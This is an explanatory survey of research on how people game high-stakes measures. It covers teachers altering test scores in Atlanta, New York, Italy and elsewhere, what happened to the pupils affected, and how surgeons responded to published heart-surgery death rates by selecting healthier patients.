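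The testing agency sent outside monitors to about a fifth of schools, chosen at random. In the south, the monitors cut manipulation in mathematics by 6.2 percentage points and lowered average scores by 0.18 standard deviations. These are averages for the whole school, although a monitor usually watched only one class in each grade.

### The Atlanta scandal

Results on Georgia's Criterion-Referenced Competency Test helped decide whether a school met its federal targets. After the 2009 test, the state had a contractor count the erasures that changed a wrong answer to a right one, and flag any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the state average. In 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, more than a fifth of classes were flagged. The same was true of only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

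The governor then appointed special investigators, who carried out more than 2,100 interviews. Their 2011 report, *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed. The 178 included 38 principals, some of whom the investigators held responsible because they should have known about the cheating.

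Some teachers pointed to the right answers during the test or signaled them by tone of voice. Others met on weekends to change answer sheets, and some made transparent overlays of the correct answers to speed up the work. A teacher at Parks Middle School confessed that he had opened the sealed test booklets with a razor blade, copied them and melted the plastic shut with a lighter. The share of the school's eighth-graders who met the state math standard had risen from 24% to 86% in a year.

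The report puts the odds of some erasure counts arising by chance at one in billions, but this assumes that erasures follow a bell curve, which may not hold for counts this extreme. The confessions are better evidence. So is the drop in the share of flagged classes at Parks from 89.5% to 4% in 2010, after press reports and with state observers in some schools.

*Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), from the Office of Governor Nathan Deal, names pressure to meet targets as the main cause of the cheating in Atlanta, though teachers who had confessed had a reason to blame pressure. Schools across Georgia faced the same federal law, and the state had no concerns about 80% of them. But Atlanta set its own targets on top of the federal ones, and its managers punished people who reported cheating. One principal made a teacher whose students had low scores crawl under a table at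 a staff meeting. Education Week (2012) reported that state investigators also found cheating in at least 11 of the 26 schools in Georgia's Dougherty district.

### Why the findings differ

Most of these results fit a simple rule. A teacher will alter a score if

B > c + pL

where B is what she gains from the change, c is the trouble it costs her (including a bad conscience), p is the chance that someone catches her, and L is what she would then lose.

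In Chicago, school probation and the end of social promotion gave teachers of the weakest classes more to gain from cheating. Security was loose and there was almost no punishment, so even a modest increase in the gain could make cheating worthwhile. In New York, cheating mostly benefited the pupil, so rating the schools may have added little to teachers' incentive to cheat. In southern Italy, teachers had almost nothing to gain from higher scores, but cheating could save them effort because inventing answers was less work than copying out the pupils' own.

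Israel's rules affected several parts of the formula. The outside exam limited how much a teacher could add to the final mark and gave the ministry a score to check her marks against. Because a teacher caught cheating could lose the bonus, a larger bonus raised L as well as B. The rules may not fully explain the fair grading, since Israeli teachers seem to have graded fairly before the bonuses too. In Atlanta, the people who were supposed to catch cheating often wanted the high scores themselves, so a teacher risked more by refusing to cheat or complaining than by joining in.

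On this account, higher stakes produce more cheating mainly where staff can change scores easily and nobody is likely to notice. No study has varied all these factors separately, and the places compared differ in many other ways. The account also doesn't fully explain Italy, where teachers in the north manipulated far fewer scores than those in the south, although they worked under the same regulations and had the same tedious copying to do. Angrist and colleagues suggest that social constraints, such as what colleagues would think, hold teachers back when formal punishment is unlikely, and these may be stronger in the north.

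## What happens to students whose scores are altered?

Suppose a New York pupil earns 62 on the algebra exam and her teacher raises it to 65, the passing score. She avoids a retake and is one exam closer to a diploma. She also has no reason to go back over the algebra she didn't understand, which she may need the next year. Whether she ends up better off depends on what she would have done after failing. If she would have studied for another term and passed, she has been spared the extra work but knows less algebra. If she would have given up on school, the three points may have allowed her to graduate.

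### Before and after the 2011 reform

Even if the records showed which pupils' scores teachers had raised, comparing those pupils with the rest would be misleading. Teachers favored well-behaved pupils, who were probably more likely to graduate anyway.

Dee and colleagues instead used the sudden end of the practice, after the state banned re-scoring in 2011 and outside teachers took over the grading. Their difference-in-differences analysis compared how outcomes changed after the reform for pupils who scored from 60 to 65 on their first attempt (up to 68 in global history) and for pupils who scored higher. A teacher who raised a 62 to a 65 kept the pupil within the lower range, so that range should contain much the same kind of pupil in both periods, but far more of them failed after the reform.

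Relative to the higher scorers, the share of pupils in the range who passed at the first attempt fell by 27.2 percentage points, and the share who graduated fell by 4.6 points. If the fall in graduation came entirely from pupils who no longer got a false pass, losing that pass cut their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points (4.6/27.2). The paper's figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 16.7.

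The gap between the two groups' graduation rates was fairly stable from 2004 to 2010, as the method requires, then widened by almost four percentage points in a year. The researchers also checked whether the kinds of pupils scoring in the range had changed. Only one of seven background traits changed significantly. The share of pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunches rose by 2.5 percentage points. The researchers left out the English and U.S. history exams, which pupils take later, because the reform affected which pupils reached them.

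The table shows the estimated effect of a raised score on the pupil who received it.

| Outcome | Effect (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Retook the exam within two years | −70.3 | −75 to −65 |
| Passed it within two years | +41.5 | +37 to +46 |
| Scored 75 or more within two years | −14.4 | −17 to −11 |
| Graduated within four years | +16.7 | +13 to +21 |
| Took the courses for an advanced diploma | −9.8 | −20 to 0 |

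The effect on graduating within six years was still 15.6 percentage points, so the extra graduates were not just finishing sooner. The loss of advanced courses is much less certain, and the data are barely compatible with no loss. The third row is better evidence that false passes left some pupils knowing less. Without the extra points, about one in seven of the pupils who received them would have studied again and reached at least 75.

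### A hundred pupils near the pass mark

Dee and colleagues turn these estimates into a rough picture of what happened to pupils with raised scores. Out of every 100:

| Pupils | If the teacher leaves the score alone | What the false pass changes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Retake the exam, pass and graduate | Saves them the retake |
| 23 | Never pass, and would not have graduated anyway | Nothing lasting |
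| 17 | Never pass, and don't graduate | They graduate |
| 10 | Retake, pass and go on to advanced courses | They don't take the advanced courses |

(The paper's conclusion says that about 80% would eventually have passed without help, but its results imply about 60% within two years.)

The last two rows are net figures. If a false pass led 15 pupils to skip advanced courses and five others to take them, the study would also report a loss of ten. The researchers cannot tell which pupils belong in which row.

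Thomas Dee and his coauthors interpret the results to mean that the extra points helped weaker pupils who might have dropped out and harmed stronger ones who needed a push. Dee told Education Week (2016) that a pupil close to dropping out is "pretty unambiguously better off over your entire life" with the extra points. The study didn't follow pupils beyond high school, so it can't support a claim that strong.

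The results for different groups of pupils don't fit this interpretation well either. Among pupils with below-average eighth-grade scores, a false pass raised graduation by 12.1 percentage points and cut advanced course-taking by 8.5. Among those with above-average scores, it raised graduation by 20.1 percentage points and had no clear effect on advanced courses. If anything, the stronger pupils gained more and lost less, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that nobody yet knows how a teacher could have told the 17 pupils from the 10.

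The differences between subjects give a better clue to how the harm arose. The loss of advanced courses was in mathematics, among pupils whose narrow fails in algebra were changed to passes. A false pass in global history seems to have made pupils more likely to take advanced mathematics. The researchers suggest that pupils who failed history had to repeat it when they could have been taking mathematics. On this account, retaking a subject helps if the next course builds on it, but otherwise takes time away from other courses.

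The effects on the city as a whole were modest. Dee and colleagues estimate that without altered scores, the graduation rate among the pupils they studied would have been 75.6% instead of 76.6%, or about 1,000 fewer graduates a year. The gap between white and Black pupils' graduation rates would have been 16.1 percentage points instead of 15.6.

These figures don't include any effect on the value of the diploma. If employers come to suspect that some graduates never met the standard, a diploma will be worth less to everyone who has one, including those who passed unaided. Schools might also teach pupils near the pass mark differently if they expect to be able to raise their scores later. The researchers say their method can't measure either effect. They also had no data on these pupils' earnings. Most research finds that a high school diploma raises earnings, but a study of Texas pupils who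 barely passed their last-chance exit exam found almost no benefit. The New York pupils were mostly in ninth or tenth grade and in a less desperate position, so the Texas result may not apply to them.

### Raised grades in Sweden and cameras in Romania

Swedish teachers also raised test scores that fell just short of a grade cutoff. *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests* (Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson, 2016) compares pupils in the range where teachers could alter scores with pupils just outside it, because there was no reform to exploit. Its main finding, as reported by Dee and colleagues, is that an inflated score added between half a year and a year to a pupil's education. In New York, a raised score added about 0.4 years of high school. The Swedish gains were larger for low-skilled pupils, and there is some evidence that these pupils also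 earned more. The Swedish design is weaker than New York's because pupils inside and outside the range know different amounts, and the researchers have to adjust for that.

The evidence from Romania comes from an attempt to stop cheating on the Baccalaureate, the country's high school exit exam. In 2010, the cheating became a national scandal after investigators revealed that teachers had handed out batches of identical answers. The next year the government began threatening teachers and students with punishment and installing cameras to monitor the exam.

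Some counties installed cameras in 2011 and others in 2012. In *Fighting Corruption in Education*, Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2017) used this difference in timing to study students who took the exam from 2009 to 2012. Because the threats were part of a national campaign, comparing the two groups of counties mainly shows what the cameras added. The researchers found that the campaign reduced corruption and that the threats worked better with cameras.

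According to the working-paper version of *Fighting Corruption in Education*, a student's ability also predicted the exam result more closely than before. But the gap in scores between poor and better-off students widened, and poor students became less likely to enter an elite university. Fraud had apparently been hiding some of poor students' disadvantage.

This does not mean that fraud was good for poor students in general. An elite university has a limited number of places, so when a poor student loses one, someone else gets it. But a pupil who graduates in New York with a raised score doesn't prevent anyone else from graduating.

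### Atlanta's pupils after the cheating stopped

Apperson, Bueno and Sass (2016), in *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, followed pupils in a city district where staff had corrected answer sheets on a large scale. The paper does not name the district, but the same researchers had already reported to Atlanta's school system on the same question in *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes* (Sass, Apperson and Bueno, 2015). That report concluded that staff had probably altered the answers of 7,064 pupils, 3,728 of whom were still in the city's schools at the start of that school year, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

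The researchers identified these pupils by the erasures on their answer sheets. If a 2009 sheet had more changes from wrong to right than 95% of sheets in 2013, when cheating had stopped, they assumed that staff had corrected it. The threshold was at least six such changes in mathematics, or at least five in reading or English.

A pupil's score will fall once nobody is adding false points, so the fall alone is not evidence of harm. The researchers therefore had to estimate what each pupil would have scored without cheating. They used results from a low-stakes national test the district gave between 2006 and 2008, discarding any that looked suspicious. They compared pupils whose papers had been altered with others in the same school and grade who had similar backgrounds and results on the low-stakes test. The table gives the difference in later scores, in standard deviations.

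| Subject | First year after the cheating | Second and third years |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −0.08 | −0.11 to −0.12 |
| English | −0.05 | −0.05 to −0.10 |
| Mathematics | −0.07 | No significant effect |

A difference of 0.07 is about what a pupil loses by having a brand-new teacher instead of one with five years' experience. Pupils with ten or more corrected answers fell further behind than those with fewer. This is consistent with cheating causing the harm, but weak pupils also had more wrong answers to correct. If the low-stakes test did not fully measure how weak they were, the comparison would exaggerate the harm.

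The most likely explanation for the harm is that pupils with false scores missed out on extra help. About 2% of all pupils repeated a grade, and those with false scores were 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points less likely to do so. Fourth-graders with false scores were also about five points less likely to enter a program for struggling pupils, though this estimate was smaller and statistically insignificant in comparisons within the same school. The most direct evidence is that pupils whose altered answers lifted them above the program's cutoff generally fell further behind in reading and English than other pupils with altered answers.

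Apperson and colleagues considered other explanations. Learning that an earlier score was false might have discouraged pupils, but their results had already dropped on the first unaltered test, before they could have known. Their attendance and behavior did not get worse either. Teachers who planned to cheat might have stopped bothering to teach, but that should have hurt classmates with untouched papers too, and pupils with corrected papers did at least as badly when the researchers compared them only with their own classmates. The data can't rule out that a teacher neglected just the pupils whose answers she meant to correct.

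The evidence that altered scores make students more likely to drop out is weak. Middle-school students whose papers had been corrected seemed six or seven percentage points more likely to drop out of high school, but the estimate fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant when they were compared with students from the same school and grade.

### Why a false score helps in one place and harms in another

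In New York, students had to pass the exam to graduate, so a false pass helped them do that. In Atlanta, the test was mainly a way to judge schools and find children who needed help. A nine-year-old there gained almost nothing from an inflated score and could lose a place in a reading program because of it.

The studies also measured different outcomes, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The New York and Swedish findings are mostly about how far pupils got in school, while the Atlanta findings are mostly about what pupils knew. New York pupils with raised scores were more likely to graduate but less likely to reach 75 on the exam, so they, like the Atlanta pupils, probably learned less of the subject.

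A large study of ordinary course grades, *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026), supports this distinction. It linked high-school records from Los Angeles and Maryland to later outcomes, including earnings. It separately measured teachers' tendency to give everyone higher grades and their particular reluctance to fail a pupil.

Teachers who raised grades across the board harmed their pupils, who later scored lower on tests, were less likely to graduate or enroll in college, and earned less. Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher one standard deviation more lenient than average in this way reduces her pupils' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year she teaches. That sum is in present value, which counts a dollar earned in the future as worth less than a dollar today. If she teaches 100 pupils a year, it comes to about $2,100 each.

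By contrast, when teachers were reluctant to fail pupils, fewer pupils repeated a grade and more graduated, much as in New York, but the long-run effects were limited. This is some reason to doubt that the 1,000 extra New York graduates each year gained as much from their diplomas as other graduates did. But the evidence is indirect, because a course grade is only one of many, while failing a single Regents exam could block a diploma.

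Lenient grading can also harm pupils who never benefit from it. *The Impact of Grade Inflation on Higher Education Enrolment and Earnings* (Nordin, Heckley and Gerdtham, 2019) studied Swedish upper secondary schools, some of which graded more generously than others, and found that able students at the stricter schools lost out, as one would expect when they compete for university places with applicants whose grades are inflated. Low-skilled women at the lenient schools also did worse, which the researchers had not expected.

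## What did report cards on heart surgery do to patients?

A surgeon can choose whom to operate on, even though she can't record a dead patient as alive the way a teacher can change a 62 to a 65. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania gave surgeons a reason to be selective when they began to publish *report cards*, which rated named hospitals and surgeons based on how many patients died after coronary artery bypass surgery. In this operation, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from the leg, arm or chest to carry blood around a blocked artery of the heart.

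Early studies credited New York's reports with a steep fall in deaths. But *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) concluded that the reports in New York and Pennsylvania left heart patients worse off on balance, at least in the first few years. The findings differ largely because the researchers counted different patients.

### Publishing a fair death rate

In 1988 New York's health commissioner saw data showing that death rates after heart surgery had differed widely between hospitals for several years. Edward Hannan, a researcher who has consulted for the state's reporting program, writes in a history of it that officials could not tell how much of the difference arose because some hospitals had sicker patients. So in 1989 the state began collecting clinical details about each patient, and in December 1990 it published every hospital's death rate for the previous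 year. *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996) recounts that the newspaper *Newsday* sued the health department. From 1992 the state published figures for individual surgeons too. Pennsylvania's first report, in November 1992, named both hospitals and surgeons. According to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*, newspapers printed New York's early rankings on their front pages.

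Both states used *risk adjustment*, which means correcting a provider's results for how ill its patients were, as far as the data show it. In New York, hospitals send the state about 40 facts about each patient, such as age and whether the kidneys have failed. Statisticians work out from the records of thousands of patients how much each fact raises the chance of death. The average of these predicted risks is the hospital's expected death rate, meaning the rate it would have if it did exactly as well as the state as a whole. The published figure is then:

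risk-adjusted death rate = (actual death rate ÷ expected death rate) × state average

The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) gives these results for 2015, when the state average was 1.56%.

| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Actual rate | Expected rate | Risk-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maimonides | 255 | 8 | 3.14% | 2.28% | 2.14% |
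| Bellevue | 113 | 2 | 1.77% | 0.95% | 2.89% |
| University Hospital, Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 16.67% | 2.06% | 12.60% |

A larger share of patients died at Maimonides than at Bellevue, but Maimonides had much sicker patients, so its adjusted rate is lower. Neither hospital's adjusted rate is reliably different from the state average. Bellevue had only two deaths, and the margin of error around its adjusted rate runs from 0.32% to 10.42%. Of the 38 hospitals in the report, only the one in Brooklyn differed from the state average by more than chance could easily explain.

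### Why a surgeon might still avoid the sick

Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why a surgeon might turn away a very sick patient even if risk adjustment worked perfectly, so that the state fully accounted for the patient's higher risk of death when rating the surgeon.

A surgeon knows more about her patients than the state does. Two patients may both be listed as diabetic even though one has a far more advanced case. The state's risk formula gives them the same expected risk, so she can improve her risk-adjusted death rate by operating on the patient with the milder case and declining the other.

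A poor surgeon can also appear as good as others by avoiding difficult operations. Suppose a good surgeon loses 1% of healthy patients and 8% of sick ones, while a poor surgeon loses 1.2% and 15%. If the poor surgeon operates only on healthy patients, it would take many thousands of operations to tell the two apart. Dranove and colleagues have only circumstantial evidence that skill matters more for sick patients. They point out that these patients are more willing to travel and pay for a better hospital.

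The last reason is fear of bad luck, which applies even when the state estimates a patient's risk correctly. Suppose a surgeon has done 100 operations, on which the state expected two deaths, and two patients died. Her ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1, so her published rate equals the state average. She now considers operating on a patient with a 10% risk of death. If he lives, her ratio falls to 2/2.1, or 0.95. If he dies, it rises to 3/2.1, or 1.43. Her expected ratio is still 1 (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1.43). But a surgeon who dreads appearing near the bottom of a published list may think a slightly better rating is not worth a one-in-ten chance of a much worse one. The fewer operations she does, the more each death changes her ratio.

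### A lower death rate and more deaths

In an invented example, a surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 80 have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10% risk. The surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, who each have a 20% risk of dying without the operation.

| | Everyone has surgery | Ten sick patients turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 80 low-risk patients | 1.6 | 1.6 |
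| Deaths among high-risk patients who have surgery | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Deaths among those turned away | 0 | 2.0 |
| **Published death rate** | **3.6%** | **2.9%** |
| **All deaths** | **3.6** | **4.6** |

The published rate falls because it covers only the 90 patients who had surgery, of whom 2.6 die. Perfect risk adjustment would cancel this gain, since the state would also expect only 2.6 deaths. But if the state can't tell from the records which patients are high-risk, it will still expect 3.6% of the 90 to die and will credit the surgeon with the whole improvement.

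Turning patients away isn't always harmful. If the ten patients the surgeon turned away had faced only a 5% risk of dying without surgery, total deaths would have fallen to 3.1, and she would have been right to decline them. The published rate would still have been 2.9%, so readers can't tell from it whether those patients were better or worse off.

### The case that the reports saved lives

Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, followed all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery and no other heart operation at the state's 30 heart surgery hospitals from 1989 to 1992. The share who died in the hospital fell by about a fifth, from 3.52% to 2.78%, and the risk-adjusted rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The researchers believed that the program had played a significant role in the decline.

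The adjusted death rate fell twice as fast as the unadjusted rate because, according to the records, patients were getting sicker. If Hannan and colleagues used the same formula as the state does now, their figures imply that the average predicted risk rose by about a third in three years. Some of that rise may have come from hospitals recording more risk factors, since each one raises the expected death rate. Burack (1999), in *Public reporting of surgical mortality*, surveyed New York's heart surgeons, and 40% said gaming of the risk factors was the part of the system that most needed improvement. In 58% of cases the surgeon or an employee filled in the data, and 45% of the surgeons picked the wrong definition of chronic lung disease, one of the conditions to be reported. But the state does check samples of medical records, and recording more risk factors can't explain the fall in the unadjusted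 rate.

Deaths after bypass surgery were falling across the country, so part of New York's improvement would probably have happened without report cards. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, allowed for this by comparing New York with the nation, using patients in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state.

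Peterson and colleagues also looked for signs that surgeons were refusing patients. If they were, more New Yorkers should have gone to other states for surgery, but the share who did so fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Elderly New Yorkers also became more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack. This is good evidence that patients in general did not lose access to surgery, but weaker evidence about the sickest patients, because surgeons could have operated on more people overall while refusing the worst cases.

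Some hospitals clearly changed how they worked. In *'Managed competition'* (1997), Mark Chassin, a coauthor of Hannan's, credits the improvement to peer pressure and the health department's work with particular hospitals, not to patients shopping around. At one hospital, 11 of 42 emergency bypass patients died in 1992 and none of 54 died in 1993. Even if each of the 54 had faced only a 10% risk of death, the chance of all of them surviving would have been about 1 in 300. The hospital also operated on more emergency patients than before, which makes it less likely that it had become more selective about them.

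### Counting everyone who had a heart attack

To learn whether the report cards saved lives or just kept deaths out of the figures, researchers need to follow the patients who were turned away. Dranove and colleagues did this by studying people who had just had a heart attack. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so a surgeon has time to decline a patient, but a heart attack is an emergency, and patients who survive the first minutes are nearly always admitted to the first hospital they reach. A report card on surgery should therefore have little effect on who appears in hospital records as a heart attack patient, even if it changes who gets an operation.

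The study used Medicare records of 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994. It used difference-in-differences to compare patients living in New York and Pennsylvania with those in the rest of the country. It also compared 968,000 elderly patients who had bypass surgery, with or without a heart attack. Because New York named surgeons later than hospitals, the researchers ran the analysis twice, dating the effect there from 1991 and then from 1993. For Pennsylvania they used 1993 both times.

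They measured how ill patients were by how much hospitals had charged Medicare and the patients for care in the year before. The table gives the average charges, adjusted for inflation. The neighboring states are Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey.

| Hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
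| Bypass patients, neighboring states | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Surgeons in the two states were operating on patients with less costly medical histories, although the population of heart attack patients there was changing much as it was elsewhere. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that the reports shifted bypass surgery to patients who were 4 to 5% less ill by this measure. The estimate was almost the same when they measured illness by days in the hospital instead of spending.

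### More surgery for the healthy, worse results for the sick

Heart attack patients in the two states became more likely to have bypass surgery. Nationally, 13.1% of heart attack patients had it within a year, and the report cards raised the rate in the two states by an estimated 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on the date used for New York. The entire increase was among healthier patients, defined as the 71% who had not been in a hospital in the year before their heart attack.

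Among the sicker 29% of patients, the rate of bypass surgery hardly changed, but they had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a narrowed artery with a tiny balloon. The share who had one within a year fell by about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points from 8.8%. Sicker and healthier patients both waited longer. Within a day of arriving, fewer of them had surgery, an angioplasty or the diagnostic procedure that usually comes first.

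The reports also seem to have had a useful effect. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for hard cases. Bypass patients at other hospitals became about 19% less ill, as measured by their past medical spending, while those at teaching hospitals stayed much the same. One would expect this if treating difficult patients was less risky for the best hospitals, or if sick patients looked harder for a good hospital.

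The table shows the estimated effect of the reports on what happened to heart attack patients over the following year. Each cell gives two estimates, one for each date.

| Outcome within a year | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital spending | +2.9% or +3.3% | +6.2% or +5.2% |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.20 or −0.18 points | +2.07 or +2.12 points |
| Return with another heart attack | −0.15 or −0.11 points | +0.40 or +0.41 points |
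| Death | +0.37 or +0.13 points | +0.35 or +0.82 points |

Across all patients, spending rose by about 4%. Healthier patients had more surgery and benefited very slightly. The report cards' effect on heart failure was about 2.3 percentage points worse for sicker patients than for healthier ones, and their effect on repeat heart attacks was about 0.5 points worse. About 9% of all heart attack patients returned with heart failure within a year, so an extra two points is a large increase.

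The evidence on deaths is much weaker. About a third of these patients died within a year, and the estimated rise of 0.45 points for the whole group could be due to chance. Of the four estimates in the last row, only the 0.82 is statistically significant.

It isn't clear how the reports could have done so much harm. According to a summary of the working paper by the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization, doctors avoided every type of surgical treatment for sicker patients (NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*). But on the main estimates, for every hundred of these patients, fewer than two procedures were lost and there were about two and a half extra readmissions. Even if each lost procedure had led to a readmission, some of the extra readmissions would remain unexplained. Delay may explain some of these. Dranove and colleagues think other changes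 in care, which their data don't show, probably also contributed.

### The same method gives the opposite answer

The researchers then applied their method only to patients who had bypass surgery, the group the favorable studies had examined. The share who died within a year now fell by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states, from a base of about 11%. The results of Peterson and colleagues are similar, implying a relative fall of 0.7 points in deaths within 30 days.

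The reports appear to have saved lives if we count only patients who had surgery, but among heart attack patients, most of whom did not have surgery, they appear to have saved none and may have led to additional deaths. The pattern matches the invented example, where the published rate fell from 3.6% to 2.9% while deaths rose from 3.6 to 4.6. Dranove and colleagues conclude that bypass deaths fell because surgeons were choosing healthier patients, not because care had improved.

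Their results don't fully establish this. Bypass patients who had been in a hospital the year before were about 2.7 percentage points more likely to die than the others, so cutting that group's share of operations by ten percentage points would have lowered the overall death rate by less than 0.3 points. Deaths also fell just as much among bypass patients who had not been in a hospital. Surgeons may have been selecting patients based on things they could see but that weren't in Medicare's records, as the theory predicts. But the operation may also have become safer, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

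The heart attack comparison could easily have missed a real improvement in surgery. Only about one in eight of these patients had a bypass, so lowering the death rate after bypass by one percentage point would have lowered the whole group's death rate by just 0.13 points, far too little for the study to detect. About three-quarters of elderly bypass patients had not recently had a heart attack, and any benefit to them is missing from the results on which Dranove and colleagues base their conclusion.

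### What the doctors reported

In 1995 Schneider and Epstein surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). Of the surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said they had more trouble finding a surgeon for such patients.

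In Burack's 1997 New York survey, 62% of surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year, mainly because of public reporting. Yet 70% said their practice had not changed. Both can be true if most surgeons refused only one or two patients, so the 62% figure gives little idea of how many people went without surgery. Refusals were more common among surgeons who had practiced for less than ten years or who did fewer than 100 cases a year. With so few cases, a single death raises a surgeon's mortality rate more.

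Burack also asked about tears in the wall of the main artery near the heart, which are very dangerous but did not count in the published figures. High-risk bypass patients were significantly more likely to go without an operation than patients with these tears. This suggests that the reports were the cause, although surgeons usually have little choice but to operate on such a tear.

Surgeons who dislike being rated have a reason to blame the ratings, and those who say they are less willing to operate may not have turned anyone away. In Pennsylvania, 79% of the doctors complained that the ratings did not adjust adequately for patients' risk. But most of the cardiologists, who were not being rated, described the same problem.

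The surveys offer weaker evidence that the reports guided patients to better surgeons. In Pennsylvania, 87% of cardiologists said the guide had little or no influence on where they referred patients, and fewer than 10% of the doctors discussed it with more than 10% of their bypass candidates. New York's reports had somewhat more influence. *Public Release of Cardiac-Surgery Outcomes Data in New-York* found that 38% of the 450 cardiologists who answered its survey said the information had affected their referrals at least somewhat.

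### How far the conclusion can be trusted

The study covers well over a million patients but only two states that introduced report cards, New York and Pennsylvania. Anything else that changed in those states' hospitals at about the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the report cards, and including more patients would not solve this problem. The statistical tests therefore make the findings look more certain than they are.

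Dranove and colleagues checked this in several ways. When they compared New York and Pennsylvania only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the rise in spending was no longer significant. The rise in heart failure among sicker patients shrank from 2.1 points to 1.5 but remained clear. In this comparison, sicker patients also had about one percentage point fewer bypass operations, which makes the harm easier to explain. When they allowed for the two states having been on a different trend from the start, the rise in heart failure was 1.6 points. The reports did not change the number of recorded heart attacks, so hospitals don't seem to have altered who counted as a heart attack patient.

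Past hospital spending is a crude measure of illness. It counts a man with badly blocked arteries as healthy if he has never been in a hospital, and a woman as sick because she broke her hip last year. It also conflicts with the clinical records, which show New York's bypass patients getting sicker over these years. The two could be compatible if surgeons were accepting older patients with more recorded conditions but fewer recent hospital stays. Errors in the measure matter less for the results on heart failure and repeat heart attacks, because hospitals recorded those directly and both also worsened slightly among all heart attack patients. The change in repeat heart attacks for that whole group, however, was too small to distinguish from zero.

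The data also end in 1994, at most four years after a report first appeared. Over a longer period, bad surgeons might leave and others might improve. According to Hannan's history, one change in New York was that surgeons with few cases and high death rates left. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes later research that found lower death rates in states that publish results, but also continued avoidance of high-risk patients.

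Dranove and colleagues blame the design of these report cards and do not conclude that report cards are harmful in general. These covered only the patients who had a particular operation, rather than everyone with a particular illness. In the invented example, a report on all 100 patients would have shown the death rate rising from 3.6% to 4.6% when the surgeon turned ten away, so she would have gained nothing by it.

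California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, using less detailed data from hospital discharge records. The researchers found no robust evidence that these reports changed who got surgery, and returns to the hospital with heart failure fell by 0.6 points relative to other states. They gave this result little weight because they doubted that the reports had much influence on doctors.

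New York kept reporting by operation, but since 2006 its published figures have excluded patients in cardiogenic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low before the operation. The health department wanted surgeons to be able to accept these patients without worrying about their ratings. The exclusion covered 610 operations from 2013 to 2015, or 1% of heart surgery in the state. It doesn't help very sick patients who are not in shock, because their deaths would still count against the surgeon.

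## Have later ratings of hospitals and nursing homes brought gaming, better care or both?

The early studies of heart surgery report cards mostly compared whole states, and their data ended in the early 1990s. Later researchers had more years of data and could follow individual hospitals after a bad rating. Governments had also begun to rate nursing homes, penalize hospitals for readmissions and limit waits in emergency departments.

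### Hospitals flagged for high death rates

When New York publishes its bypass results, it flags hospitals whose risk-adjusted death rates differ from the state average by more than chance would easily explain. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, studied what happened to flagged hospitals between 1991 and 1999. They compared each hospital's results after its first flag with its earlier results, allowing for statewide changes from year to year.

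In the year after being flagged for high mortality, a hospital did about five fewer bypass operations a month, a tenth of the average hospital's caseload. Nearly all of the drop was in patients with a below-average predicted risk of death, and the number of high-risk patients did not change. If these hospitals had been turning away sicker patients to improve their ratings, they should have lost high-risk patients first. Healthier patients may have had more time to look for another hospital, or surgeons who did mostly routine cases may have left.

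Hospitals flagged for high mortality had an average risk-adjusted death rate of 3.82% before the flag. The rate fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first year afterward, or about 12 deaths per thousand operations, and the improvement lasted three years. Hospitals flagged for low mortality did not gain a significant number of patients, and their death rates barely changed.

Some of the improvement may only reflect the end of bad luck, since a hospital is more likely to be flagged after an unusually bad spell. New York published its results two or three years late, which gave an unlucky hospital's death rate time to recover before the flag appeared. The delay reduces the problem, but the bad years still raise the average death rate before the flag. Cutler and colleagues also mention an earlier study that weakens the case for New York's reports as a whole. It found that between 1990 and 1992,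 deaths after bypass surgery fell about as fast in Massachusetts, which had no report cards at the time, as in New York.

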